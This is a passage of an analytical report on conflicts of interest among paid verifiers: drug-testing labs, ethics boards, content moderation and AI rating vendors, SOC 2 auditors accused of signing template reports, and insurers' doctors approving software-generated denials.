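Cetero is the clearest case of an insider reporting possible misconduct. A whistleblower prompted the company to tell the FDA in June 2009 about possible wrongdoing at its Houston laboratory. Cetero Research (2011) publicly attributed the problem to a few chemists who had recorded inaccurate dates and times. But the lead FDA inspector told ProPublica that the laboratory's president handed over eight carts of files in May 2010, admitted that much of the work was fraudulent and said, "You got us." The FDA warned that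 sponsors might have to repeat or confirm studies from the previous five years. It declined to name the drugs, citing commercial confidentiality, but ProPublica's *Six Drugs the FDA Doesn't Want You to Know Relied on Tainted Data* identified six of them.

No client in these accounts discovered the problem first, although some could have. Semler's matching curves were within single studies, so a sponsor that plotted the volunteers' results might have seen them. But a sponsor whose study had passed had little reason to look. The only competitor mentioned is the one Semler accused of sabotage.

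A client would have had more trouble discovering that a laboratory had copied data from another client's study. The FDA receives reports from many device makers and could compare them, and its *Notification of Data Integrity* attributes the finding against Mid-Link to the agency's own data analysis. Similarly, two AI vendors that hire the same reviewer would not notice if both received the same comments with the names changed. A certification scheme that kept every auditor's report could easily search for such copying.

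Regulators may seem the best at detecting misconduct partly because they wrote most of the records. A sponsor that became suspicious and quietly changed laboratories would not appear in them. Regulators can also be slow, so a laboratory can earn fees for years before it faces a penalty. According to Semler, the FDA had already inspected one of the firm's facilities six times in connection with earlier drug approvals. Spanish inspectors first reported irregularities at Synapse in 2020, according to The Connexion's *72 medications used in France suspended due to 'irregularities'*, but the European Commission didn't ask countries to suspend the medicines until May 2024.

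The product counts are a poor measure of harm. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) allowed about 300 of the products GVK had tested to stay on sale because their makers had other evidence, according to its *GVK Biosciences*. The same document reports no sign of harm or lack of effectiveness from GVK's studies, and the EMA's *Semler* reports none from Semler's. Companies supplied alternative studies of some drugs that Semler had tested, and these confirmed bioequivalence. The generics may often have been fine even though the tests were fake, which helps to explain how a dishonest tester can go unnoticed for so long.

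The counts also use different units. The EMA counted each form and strength of a GVK-tested medicine separately, so one drug sold in three tablet strengths could add three to the total. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), there is no public total for Raptim Research, an Indian firm whose data the FDA partly rejected in March 2025. The FDA said it would consider Raptim's studies on volunteers case by case.

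These cases don't show what share of CROs cheat, because regulators rarely report how many firms they inspected and found honest. Five dishonest firms would be 10% of 50 inspected, but only 1% of 500. Even that percentage would be misleading if inspectors mainly visited firms they already suspected. Similarly, the number of Indian firms in the table may reflect where companies send this work, or where inspectors look, more than how honest Indian firms are.

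### A fake device and three ethics boards

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, tested ethics boards with a fake study, a form of planted error. They invented a device company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device meant to help women heal after surgery. The device's features matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The study plan was vague and mentioned animal tests that had never happened. The investigators sent it to three commercial boards, chosen because they required relatively little initial paperwork.

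The first board, whose website advertised fast reviews and a "triple check" for quality, approved the study unanimously. It asked for small changes, mainly to make the consent form readable for a ten-year-old, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe." The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device. The board didn't check this claim, though a search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance.

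The second board asked for the results of the animal tests, and its manager worried that the device could cause infections. An employee later called the plan "awful." The third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and its members voted unanimously against the study. One member called it the riskiest study he had seen on that board. The investigators withdrew because the boards' questions were too technical for them to answer. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

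The investigators also set up a fake ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others asked about its services. The US health department listed the fake board in its online directory without checking whether it existed. The department then approved the fake device company's pledge to follow research rules, which named the fake board as the reviewer. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and pledges a month. Officials said the pledge process gave no meaningful protection against manipulation, but staff at one of the boards that rejected the study said the resulting approval number had made the company seem credible. A public register of AI auditors could mislead customers in the same way if the agency running it checks only that applicants have completed the form.

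The first board, Coast IRB, agreed the following month to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and then closed, as Koustas (2009) reports in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. The other two boards were also paid by their clients but rejected the study, so the fee alone can't explain Coast's approval. The investigators tested no university boards, so their results don't show whether commercial boards are worse. The results also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the investigators tested only three boards and picked them for their light paperwork.

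The congressman behind the inquiry also wanted to know whether researchers were shopping for boards that approved studies quickly and cheaply, according to BioWorld. The test could show only that shopping would work. If a third of boards would approve a study this bad, a sponsor that tried three at random would have about a 70% chance of at least one approval. It remains unclear how often sponsors do this.

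A 2023 GAO report on ethics boards found that independent boards' share of reviews of new drug research had grown from about a quarter in 2012 to nearly half in 2021. It also found that private equity investors had bought into the industry and that boards had merged. Mergers leave sponsors with fewer boards to shop among. They could also concentrate the work in firms that depend on a few large drug companies, but the GAO's figures don't show whether this has made approval easier to get.

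### The same drugs under different sponsors

Inspectors look for false records, but economists and medical researchers have also asked whether trials favour the company that pays for them even when the records are genuine. The 2017 Cochrane review of industry sponsorship, by Lundh and colleagues, combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. It found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference, and the industry's studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment).

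*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics under different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies get better results because they test better drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

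Oostrom found that across 509 published trials, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, about half the average advantage of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, where the average likelihood was 39%. The gap was larger when Oostrom compared only trials funded by different companies than when the comparison included trials with no industry funding, perhaps because rival companies influence the results in opposite directions.

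Most of the effect seems to come from trials that companies never published. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, while this relationship was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Oostrom estimated that if all the missing trials were visible, the gap would shrink by about half under one assumption about their number and by about 90% under another. Differences in dosage, patients and other recorded features of the trials explained only about 4% of the gap, although the margin of error allowed for up to 45%.

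The size of the publication effect is therefore uncertain. The antipsychotic trials alone were too few to show a clear sponsorship effect, and Kush Dhody, who runs a CRO, warned in Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* that the results might not apply to other kinds of drugs. Oostrom measured the influence of sponsors, who may or may not have hired a CRO, so the results don't measure how much CROs favour their clients.

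An inspector could visit every hospital in a published trial, find real patients and accurate records, and still miss this bias, because it comes from results that stay unpublished. The same bias arises when rating agencies are honest but their clients publish only the ratings they like. The sponsorship effect shrank after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, though other transparency rules and norms were changing at the same time.

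## Content moderation and AI rating vendors: contracts, quality scores and workers' accounts

A social media platform that pays a firm to review posts acts on the firm's decisions, so it has a reason to check them. It has less to gain from wrong decisions than a drug company, which can profit when a laboratory fakes a pass for its product. The platform's reliance on the reviews should remove much of the leniency found in credit ratings, but vendors are still under pressure to work fast and to agree with the client.

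### What a platform buys

Facebook has hired at least ten consulting and staffing firms since 2012 to sort through posts, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation published in The Irish Times as *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*. Accenture, the largest, supplied more than a third of about 15,000 moderators. Its contracts with Facebook were worth at least $500 million a year, including other services. Fox News reports that Cognizant, another vendor, had a two-year contract worth $200 million.

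A platform that pays its vendor by the hour needs a speed target because the vendor has no reason to hurry, while paying by the item rewards speed and makes an accuracy target more important. Some contracts mix the two. According to TaskUs' 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*), its fees generally have a minimum and a maximum that depend on how the volume of work compares with the client's forecast. Contracts typically last one to three years, and some let the client leave at any time with notice. Missing a service requirement can reduce what TaskUs earns.

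In *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) described a Cognizant office in Phoenix, Arizona, where moderators earned $15 an hour and one of them made about 1,500 decisions a week. For a 40-hour week, that moderator would be paid about 40 cents per decision.

### One post, from queue to score

Suppose a post in the Phoenix queue offers "brown sugar, fresh batch, message me." The moderator must decide whether it breaks Facebook's rules and, if so, which rule. Removing it for the wrong reason counts as an error. She usually spends less than 30 seconds on a post. She can ask a more experienced colleague, but waiting takes time, and managers want an explanation if her daily total of posts falls into the 200s.

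Each week, Facebook randomly selects 50 or 60 of one Cognizant moderator's decisions. Another Cognizant employee reviews them, and Facebook's own staff then review some of that employee's work. The moderator's accuracy score depends on how often the auditors agree with her.

She thinks there is a 70% chance that the post is selling heroin. But from past audits, she also thinks there is a 60% chance that the auditor will take it for a baking advertisement and leave it up. If she removes the post, she has a 40% chance of matching the auditor. If she leaves it up, she has a 60% chance. In general, if $q$ is the chance that the auditor would remove a post, she gets the best score by removing it whenever

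$$q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The moderator's own estimate of whether the post breaks the rules doesn't appear. This does no harm when the auditors are usually right, because predicting their decision then leads to the same answer as judging the post. It does harm on posts the auditors tend to get wrong, where Facebook would benefit most from an independent opinion.

One Phoenix moderator made the same complaint to Newton. He said "this number is fake" because Cognizant would count as correct even if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale.

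That goes too far, because Facebook writes the rules and is paying people to apply them. The same moderator was offended by a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, but the rules at the time allowed it because autism wasn't a protected characteristic. Removing it would have been a mistake, whatever he thought of the rule. Agreement with Facebook's staff is a reasonable measure of accuracy on what Facebook's policy means, but a worse one on questions of fact, such as whether someone is selling heroin.

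The audits make outright rubber-stamping risky. The reviewer in the earlier example, who only glances at documents, is penalized on about one document in 200. Facebook checks about one decision in 27, whether or not anyone has complained, so a moderator who clicked at random would probably be in trouble within a week.

Cognizant also has a conflict of interest in these audits, because it wants a high score from Facebook and its own employee does the first review. A second review by Facebook's staff limits the effect of this conflict, but only on the decisions they check.

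### Targets of 95% and 98%

Facebook set an accuracy target of 95% for Phoenix, which was scoring about 92% when Newton wrote. The target at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). Outsource Accelerator describes this target as contractual. It says Tampa consistently missed the target and was Facebook's lowest-performing site in North America. Cognizant replied that it dealt professionally with workplace issues at all its facilities, and Facebook promised to audit its partners' sites. The Irish Times reports that Accenture's moderators said they could lose their jobs if they made mistakes more than 5% of the time.

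An audit of 50 decisions is a noisy test of whether a moderator meets such targets. The table shows how often a moderator would miss each target in a single week by chance, assuming errors are independent.

| Moderator's true rate of agreement with auditors | Misses a 95% target | Misses a 98% target |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8% of weeks | 26% of weeks |
| 95% | 46% of weeks | 72% of weeks |
| 90% | 89% of weeks | 97% of weeks |

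A manager could reduce this noise by averaging over several weeks. But Newton reports that moderators in Phoenix could be fired for a handful of errors a week, so some good moderators may have lost their jobs through bad luck.

A target can also be too high to reach through careful work alone. Facebook's moderators had to consult public rules, longer internal rules and another 15,000 words of commentary, and clarifications arrived almost daily. One update in January 2019 allowed "I hate all men" if the writer had just been through a breakup. If two Facebook auditors would disagree about 5% of posts, a moderator as good as they are will score about 95%. She can reach 98% only by learning how each auditor judges the posts they disagree about.

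Cognizant announced in 2019 that it would leave content moderation, so these targets are no longer current. In *The People Behind the Screens*, a 2025 report by the international union federation UNI Global Union, a moderator in Colombia complains that the quality standard changes every month and that workers who miss it lose their bonuses.

### Why speed tends to win

A manager can see how many posts each moderator has finished, but finds out whether the decision was right for only about 4% of them. Suppose spending an extra 30 seconds on a hard post raised a moderator's chance of matching the auditor from 70% to 90%. Because Facebook checks only one decision in 27, she would have to do this about 136 times to avoid one recorded error. That would take more than an hour, in which she could have finished another 136 posts.

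The trade-off gets worse when pay depends on output. Many of the moderators UNI Global Union interviewed said productivity bonuses made up as much as half their pay. One in Tunisia said daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that workers watched videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Workers also said they often switched off a tool that blurs disturbing images, because they couldn't label blurred images precisely enough to meet their targets.

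### How much weight the workers' accounts can bear

Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees, almost all under pseudonyms, about a site with 1,000 moderators. UNI Global Union, which surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty workers, is a federation of unions and so has an interest in showing bad conditions. People who are angry about a job are probably more willing to talk about it, and a moderator with a low score has a reason to call the score fake.

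Nondisclosure agreements make these problems harder to fix. Most of the people interviewed for the article in The Irish Times spoke anonymously because of such agreements and fear of reprisal. But the reporters interviewed more than 40 people and reviewed company documents and legal records.

Workers' accounts are most convincing about things they see directly, such as targets, pay and time spent on each post. People at different vendors, in different countries and years, describe similar pressures, and TaskUs's own description of its contracts is consistent with what they say. Workers know much less about how many wrong decisions the audits miss, and none of these accounts can show whether the share is 1% or half.

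The companies dispute some of this. Accenture called the work essential to keeping the internet safe and said it was committed to helping its moderators succeed. Facebook said it worked closely with its partners on how to support their teams. TaskUs reports that 70% of the employees who answered its 2025 survey gave it a 9 or 10 out of 10, though moderators are only part of its workforce. It also reports that 81% of the clients who responded agreed that it regularly met their performance expectations. That is good evidence that TaskUs gives clients what they ask for, but not necessarily that its moderation decisions are right.

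### Vendors that depend on Meta

The Irish Times reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, provided about a third of TaskUs's business in 2021, or $150 million a year. In 2025 it provided 26%, according to TaskUs, and the five largest clients together provided 45%. Meta's payments roughly doubled over that period, to about $308 million, but its share fell because the rest of the business grew faster. The payments cover several services, not only moderation.

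By the second quarter of 2026, the largest client's share of TaskUs's revenue had fallen to 20%. TaskUs (2026) told investors that revenue from this client was about 22% lower than a year earlier, and that it expected the client's automation and cost-cutting to reduce revenue further.

Even 20% is about twice the 9% limit from the earlier example of fee dependence. But Meta isn't usually the party being assessed, and it doesn't want TaskUs to hide a post selling heroin. Its influence matters more when it asks for faster work at a lower price, because a vendor that relies heavily on Meta's fees will find it hard to reply that moderators need a full minute per post.

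A vendor may also hesitate to tell Meta that a rule isn't working. Joshua Sklar, a former Accenture moderator, told reporters that workers who raised content problems directly with Facebook risked a reprimand, which made Facebook slower to learn about problems. Facebook said that anyone filtering content could escalate concerns.

Facebook accounted for only a small fraction of Accenture's income, but when Accenture's chief executive questioned the moderation work in 2019, executives who oversaw the account argued that the client was too lucrative to lose. Accenture kept the contracts, and The Irish Times reports that the firm later restricted new moderation clients. The dispute suggests that a client's share of a firm's total revenue can understate its influence on the people who manage its account. It was about harm to workers and to Accenture's reputation, however, so it isn't evidence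 that Accenture skewed its decisions about posts.

The $500 million figure is now a poor estimate of what Accenture earns from Meta. Meta (2026) said in March that it would reduce its reliance on outside vendors over the next few years as AI systems took over more of the work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the vendors that have supplied moderators. TaskUs expects to benefit as its largest client consolidates its vendors, but a vendor that hopes to be kept has even less reason to challenge its client.

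Automation could also make an unchanged accuracy target harder to meet. Suppose half of all posts are easy and half are hard, and moderators agree with auditors on 99% of the easy posts and 85% of the hard ones. Their overall score is 92%. If an AI system takes over the easy posts, the same moderators will score 85%, even if they work just as carefully as before.

### When the same firms check AI answers

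TaskUs also sells human feedback to companies that build AI. Its staff rate and correct the output of language models and try to provoke harmful answers. It offers specialists in fields such as biology and mathematics, and uses freelancers for some labelling tasks. According to figures from TaskUs, its revenue from AI services rose from about $139 million in 2024 (14% of the total) to about $213 million in 2025 (18%).

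The client still pays for the result and relies on it, but a rater's agreement with the client is a weaker measure of accuracy here. An AI company can decide how polite its chatbot should be, so a rater who disagrees is applying the wrong standard. But whether two drugs interact is a matter of fact, and if the company's reference answer is wrong, a rater who correctly disagrees loses points.

A rater who approves everything can also score too well on raw agreement. If 95% of an AI system's answers are sound and the auditor judges all of them correctly, a rater who approves every answer without reading it will score 95%. Approving everything should work less well in moderation, where software or users have often flagged the posts already. A client could avoid rewarding blanket approval by scoring raters separately on the share of faults they catch, using planted errors if real ones are too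 rare.

Time limits are a bigger problem for AI answers than for most posts. A 500-word answer takes about two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater with ten minutes has eight left to check facts. If the client halves the limit to five minutes, the rater has only three left for checking, a cut of more than 60%. The rater will probably still meet the deadline by judging whether the answer sounds right.

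Raters can save time by having a chatbot do the rating, and a score based on agreement may reward them for it. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, a rater working alone judges 85% of them correctly, and an auditor judges 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree 78% of the time. If the rater secretly switches to an AI tool that is right 90% of the time, agreement rises to 82%. If the auditor also uses the tool and it gives them both the same answers, agreement rises to 100%, although one judgement in ten is still wrong.

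The ratings in this example become slightly more accurate, so a client that only wanted the best available answer might not mind. But it would be paying human wages for output it could have generated itself. It would also lose its independent check, and if it trained its next model on the ratings, it could pass the tool's mistakes on to that model.

A vendor would struggle to notice this from a rater's screen alone, since the rater could type the question into a phone. The Phoenix moderators had to leave their phones in lockers, but a freelancer at home doesn't. TaskUs warns investors that remote work makes employee misconduct harder to detect. The cases it describes involve staff who gave themselves credits for clients' services or collected customers' payment details, not fake ratings, but the same lack of supervision would also make it easier to fake ratings at home.

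A good score also covers only the work the client chose to send. TaskUs notes that its clients' systems select the posts for review and may miss some that break the rules. An AI company could likewise get excellent results by sending raters only short, ordinary questions, even if its customers ask harder ones, such as questions about tax law.

### When the platform needs a good result

A platform has less reason to want accurate figures when it uses them to convince someone else. It is then the assessed party, and the public or a regulator is the relying party. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to publish information about the accuracy of their automated moderation. It also requires the largest platforms to hire outside auditors, and limits how long those auditors can serve.

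Meta made such a comparison when it announced its plan to use fewer vendors. It said its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. These are large improvements, and Meta has an interest in stopping scams on its own platform. But it didn't publish the underlying error rates, so a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

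The error rate also depends on what the reviewer counts as a mistake. Suppose a platform's AI system removes 1,000 posts, and 50 of the removals are clearly wrong and another 50 are doubtful. A strict reviewer reports an error rate of 10%, and a lenient one reports 5%. If the reviewer works for a vendor that depends on the platform, the vendor has a reason to prefer the lower figure. Here it also has a reason to prefer the higher one, because the more accurate the AI system is reported to be, the more easily the platform can replace the vendor's staff.

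## Cases of people paid to sign off machine-prepared work

Content moderators decide on each post themselves, but in some other businesses, software writes the result and a company pays a person only to sign it. The signature is supposed to mean that someone with the right training checked the work and would have stopped it if it were wrong.

The most detailed recent accusation concerns Delve, a US start-up whose software helps companies get security audits. In March 2026 an anonymous client accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions in advance for accounting firms to sign (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies the accusation.

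### What a SOC 2 report is

Large companies often won't buy software from a supplier until they have seen its SOC 2 report. In the report, an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls after examining them. Controls are safeguards such as background checks on staff or the deletion of data when a customer leaves. The report can cover some or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which was three months for the Delve clients that DeepDelver describes.

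The supplier describes its own systems, but the accountant has to choose the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions. Only a licensed accountant may sign. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the accountants' professional body (AICPA), compares the level of assurance to that of a financial audit.

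The supplier chooses and pays the accountant, so this is an assessed-party-pays arrangement. Software vendors are now involved too. Their programs can pull evidence straight from a client's systems, which saves an honest accountant from sorting through dozens of screenshots. Some vendors also refer clients to accounting firms. Weeks before the accusation against Delve, accountants warned in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) that a few people in these referral networks might be signing very large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a firm would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with these firms, so it benefits if buyers distrust them.

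### What the leaked drafts contain

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients learned by email that anyone could open a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports. In a letter to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed human error. DeepDelver and people at other client companies then searched the 575 leaked files for repeated text. The files were 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, another security standard.

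In the best-known count from the Delve case, one sentence about software that scans devices appears in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appears in 492. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarises the accusation as one of identical audit reports, but the count doesn't establish that, because two reports can share a sentence without being nearly identical. Both sentences also come from the description of the client's systems, which a software vendor may reasonably help the client write.

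More seriously, according to DeepDelver, the 259 Type II reports repeat conclusions by the accountant that should depend on what happened at each client. All 259 state that the accountant couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents", with the same missing verb. Each also states that the client had no significant changes in key staff or roles, and that it lost no customer whose data it would have had to delete. In every report, the conclusion given for cyber insurance is about a different subject.

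If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in three months, the chance that 259 independent companies would all keep every customer is $0.95^{259}$, or less than two in a million. Even if each company's chance of losing a customer were 1%, the probability would be only about 7%. Some files may be duplicates or tests, so there were probably fewer than 259 companies, but not few enough to make coincidence a plausible explanation.

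Other traces point to a template. Someone had typed "g" into nearly every field of one spreadsheet row, and a draft report had "g" in place of the client's details. When the cloud provider's name changed, the text around it stayed the same. One client, a subsidiary of a listed company, replaced the standard description with a much more detailed one, but its report still had the same tests and conclusions as everyone else's.

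This is strong evidence that software produced the drafts, including their conclusions. It is weaker evidence about what the accountants did next, because they could have run every test and changed the text wherever the results disagreed. DeepDelver says they didn't, and that the final reports match the drafts, but shows the comparison for only a couple of clients. Unchanged wording doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests, although an accountant who had run them would probably have noticed that the conclusion given for insurance was about something else.

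### Who gained at each step

DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000, came down to $13,000 during the sales call, and dropped to $6,000 once the client seemed serious about a competitor. The lower price also included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. DeepDelver later approached one of the audit firms directly, and the firm offered both audits for under $2,000.

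If Delve paid about $2,000 for the audits, it had $4,000 left. Spending all of that on the penetration test would have paid for the work at $20 an hour and left nothing for the software or Delve's own staff. DeepDelver says the test never took place and that Delve accepted an automated scan instead.

On this account, the arrangement suited everyone involved in producing the report. Delve made a sale, and the accounting firm got clients without looking for them. The client clicked through forms that Delve had already filled in, including minutes of a board meeting that never happened, and could publish a web page listing security measures before it had done any work. If the accounting firm tested nothing, most of its share of the fee was profit, and only a large expected penalty would have made real testing worth the cost.

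Some of the client's customers were also content. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never looked at the report and just ticked a box. The risk fell on the people whose data the client held, who had no part in the arrangement.

Stricter customers asked to see the penetration test and the risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals. DeepDelver is therefore a well-informed witness with a stake in the matter. The company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and gave customers false answers based on them, so it has a reason to blame Delve.

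DeepDelver also says that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients went through two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. An audit firm that gets most of its work from one software vendor could be more dependent than its client list suggests. In DeAngelo's model, an auditor with 300 equal clients can easily afford to lose one. But if the vendor sent all 300 and would stop sending more after a few unfavorable reports, the auditor in effect has one client.

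The 99% figure doesn't show this, because it measures how much Delve used the two firms, not how much of their income came from Delve. Scape, one of Delve's clients, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that Accorp claimed on its website to have customers as large as PwC and Vodafone.

Under the AICPA's ethics guidance, set out in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), getting a large share of referrals from one software vendor may threaten an accountant's independence. Similar concerns apply to vendors that set the accountant's fee or deadline, and to promises such as a "100% pass rate". DeepDelver says Delve told clients that it had never failed an audit.

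### Delve's denials and the accountants' response

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it gives clients a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Clients can choose their own auditor. Delve says its templates come from auditors, and that shared wording is normal because most such platforms use a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. It describes the pre-filled minutes as a starting point for clients to correct. In a later post, quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026), it added, "We have never signed an audit report."

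The argument about standards explains why so many reports list the same controls in the same words, but not why 259 sets of test results would agree. Delve was accused of writing the reports that others signed, not of signing them itself. The accountants should have recorded each test in their working papers, which would settle this better than any comparison of wording.

Delve also offered its customers a free second audit by an independent, peer-reviewed firm, a free penetration test, and direct contact with auditors. A customer could learn a good deal from a real second audit, but Delve would still be introducing the auditor and presumably paying, so the auditor would have a reason to keep Delve happy. Inc. reports that several clients, including the AI company Lovable, said they were moving to rival platforms.

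The AICPA said it would take action concerning its members if it found that the auditors involved had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or had not enrolled in peer review, according to Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. In peer review, other accountants inspect an enrolled firm's work once every three years (AICPA's *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). Scape mentioned Accorp's peer-reviewed status when it reassured its own customers. Outsiders could easily check little more than that status, which gave them limited assurance because a firm can sign many reports in three years.

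The AICPA now warns the inspectors that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If deadlines look unreasonable, an inspector may pick about five reports from different partners and check for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the firm hasn't adapted its work to each client, the inspector should treat the engagements as failing professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its finished work. The AICPA planned to start contacting the inspectors of firms with SOC 2 practices in June 2026.

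In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft adds AI risks such as manipulated prompts and poisoned training data. This would change what accountants look for, but not who chooses or pays them. These measures apply to the whole profession, and none is a finding against Delve or its auditors. Pawlicki says most firms do the work properly.

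### Doctors who approve refusals

People are also paid to sign off refusals prepared by software. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna would cover for it. If the two didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

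A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors approved denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software and not AI, that it covered inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after patients had received their care. Many of these claims may have required little judgment, but in that case the doctor's signature added only the appearance of a medical decision. The claims date from 2022 and are not evidence of Cigna's current practice, but they illustrate how fast people can sign when software has already done the work.

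Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, began a related experiment called the WISeR model in January 2026. Private companies in six states use AI and other tools to review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and knee operations. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to confirm a refusal. The companies earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work.

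This contingent fee rewards refusals. Suppose a company earns 15% of what Medicare saves. It then earns $750 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. If doctors or patients get one in ten wrongful refusals reversed, and the company loses its fee when they do, a wrongful refusal still earns it $675 on average. Medicare would have to charge the company more than $6,750 per reversal to make such refusals unprofitable. The clinician who confirms the refusal works for the same company, so her signature is only a partial safeguard.

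A credit rating agency paid only for good ratings has the opposite conflict of interest. Taking the choice of verifier away from the assessed party, as Medicare does here, doesn't remove the conflict if the fee still depends on the verifier's decision. A high refusal rate wouldn't prove that the WISeR companies refuse too much, because Medicare picked treatments that it thought doctors overuse. Better evidence would come from having clinicians on a flat fee review a random sample of both refusals and approvals.

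### Buying only the signature

Cigna's doctors were employees, but in other cases the people who prepare the work pay outside professionals to sign it. In June 2025 a US jury convicted the chief executive of the company behind DMERx, an online platform that generated doctors' orders for products such as orthopaedic braces. According to the US Department of Justice, telemedicine companies paid doctors to sign the orders after a short phone call with the patient, or after no contact at all. Suppliers then used the signed orders to bill Medicare and other insurers, which paid more than $360 million.

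The platform filled in templates, which is much simpler than writing a medical opinion as a modern AI system might, but the division of labour was the same. As with the engineer's seal, a signed order looked the same whether or not the doctor had examined the patient.

Engineers call this practice plan stamping. The US National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members not to sign plans "not prepared under their direction and control", so a careful reading at the end is not enough. For the AI-drafted staircase in the earlier example, the engineer would have to be in charge of the work from the start, for instance by setting the loads and deciding which results to recalculate by hand.

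The SOC 2 standards have a similar purpose, since they require the accountant to design the tests instead of approving tests that someone else wrote. Both rules are hard to enforce from the finished document alone. To find out whether an engineer had directed the work, a permit office would have to ask for dated notes and corrected drafts, and an AI system could now produce convincing versions of those too.

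### Signs of a mill, and innocent explanations

A mill is a business that sells signatures in bulk with little or no checking. Buyers can look for four signs of a mill, but an honest verifier might show any of them.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Standard controls and a shared template | Whether results differ where clients differ |
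| No failures | Clients fix problems before the check, or withdraw | How many clients withdrew or had to make changes |
| Implausible speed | Software gathered the evidence beforehand | Staff hours for each signed result |
| One referral channel | The verifier specialises in one vendor's software | Whether the verifier has reported faults in clients from that channel |

Identical text is the easiest sign to look for, but it is the weakest evidence when it appears in a description or a list of controls. It is stronger evidence when it appears in a result that should vary. For example, a customer could check whether a supplier announced a new head of security during a period when, according to its report, no key roles changed.

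A run of passes is hard to interpret without knowing how often clients ought to fail. If an honest check would fail 2% of properly prepared clients, the chance of 100 passes in a row is about 13%. If it would fail 10%, the chance is less than 1 in 30,000. A verifier who first helps clients fix faults may rightly pass nearly all of them, so the number of faults found is more useful than the final pass rate.

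A firm's speed is best judged against its number of staff. If a careful SOC 2 examination takes 40 hours, a firm that signs 500 a year needs 20,000 hours of work, or about eleven full-time people. A firm with two accountants would need a very good explanation. Software might legitimately cut the 40 hours to 15, but the firm would still need about four people.

Several signs that a verifier is a mill should be more convincing than one, but by less than it seems. Suppose 5% of verifiers are mills, and any given sign appears in 90% of mills and 20% of honest firms. A firm with one sign then has about a 19% chance of being a mill. With three signs the chance rises to 83% if the signs are independent, but in this market they often won't be. An honest firm that works only with clients of one software vendor will have a single referral channel, similar reports and short turnaround times, all for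 the same reason, so the three signs together might be hardly more informative than one.

Results can also be unsound when these signs are absent. Lovable's auditor was a different firm, Prescient, and DeepDelver accepts that Prescient's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. But DeepDelver says the evidence included the same fictitious board minutes that other Delve clients received. An accountant who saw only one set of those minutes would have had little reason to doubt them.

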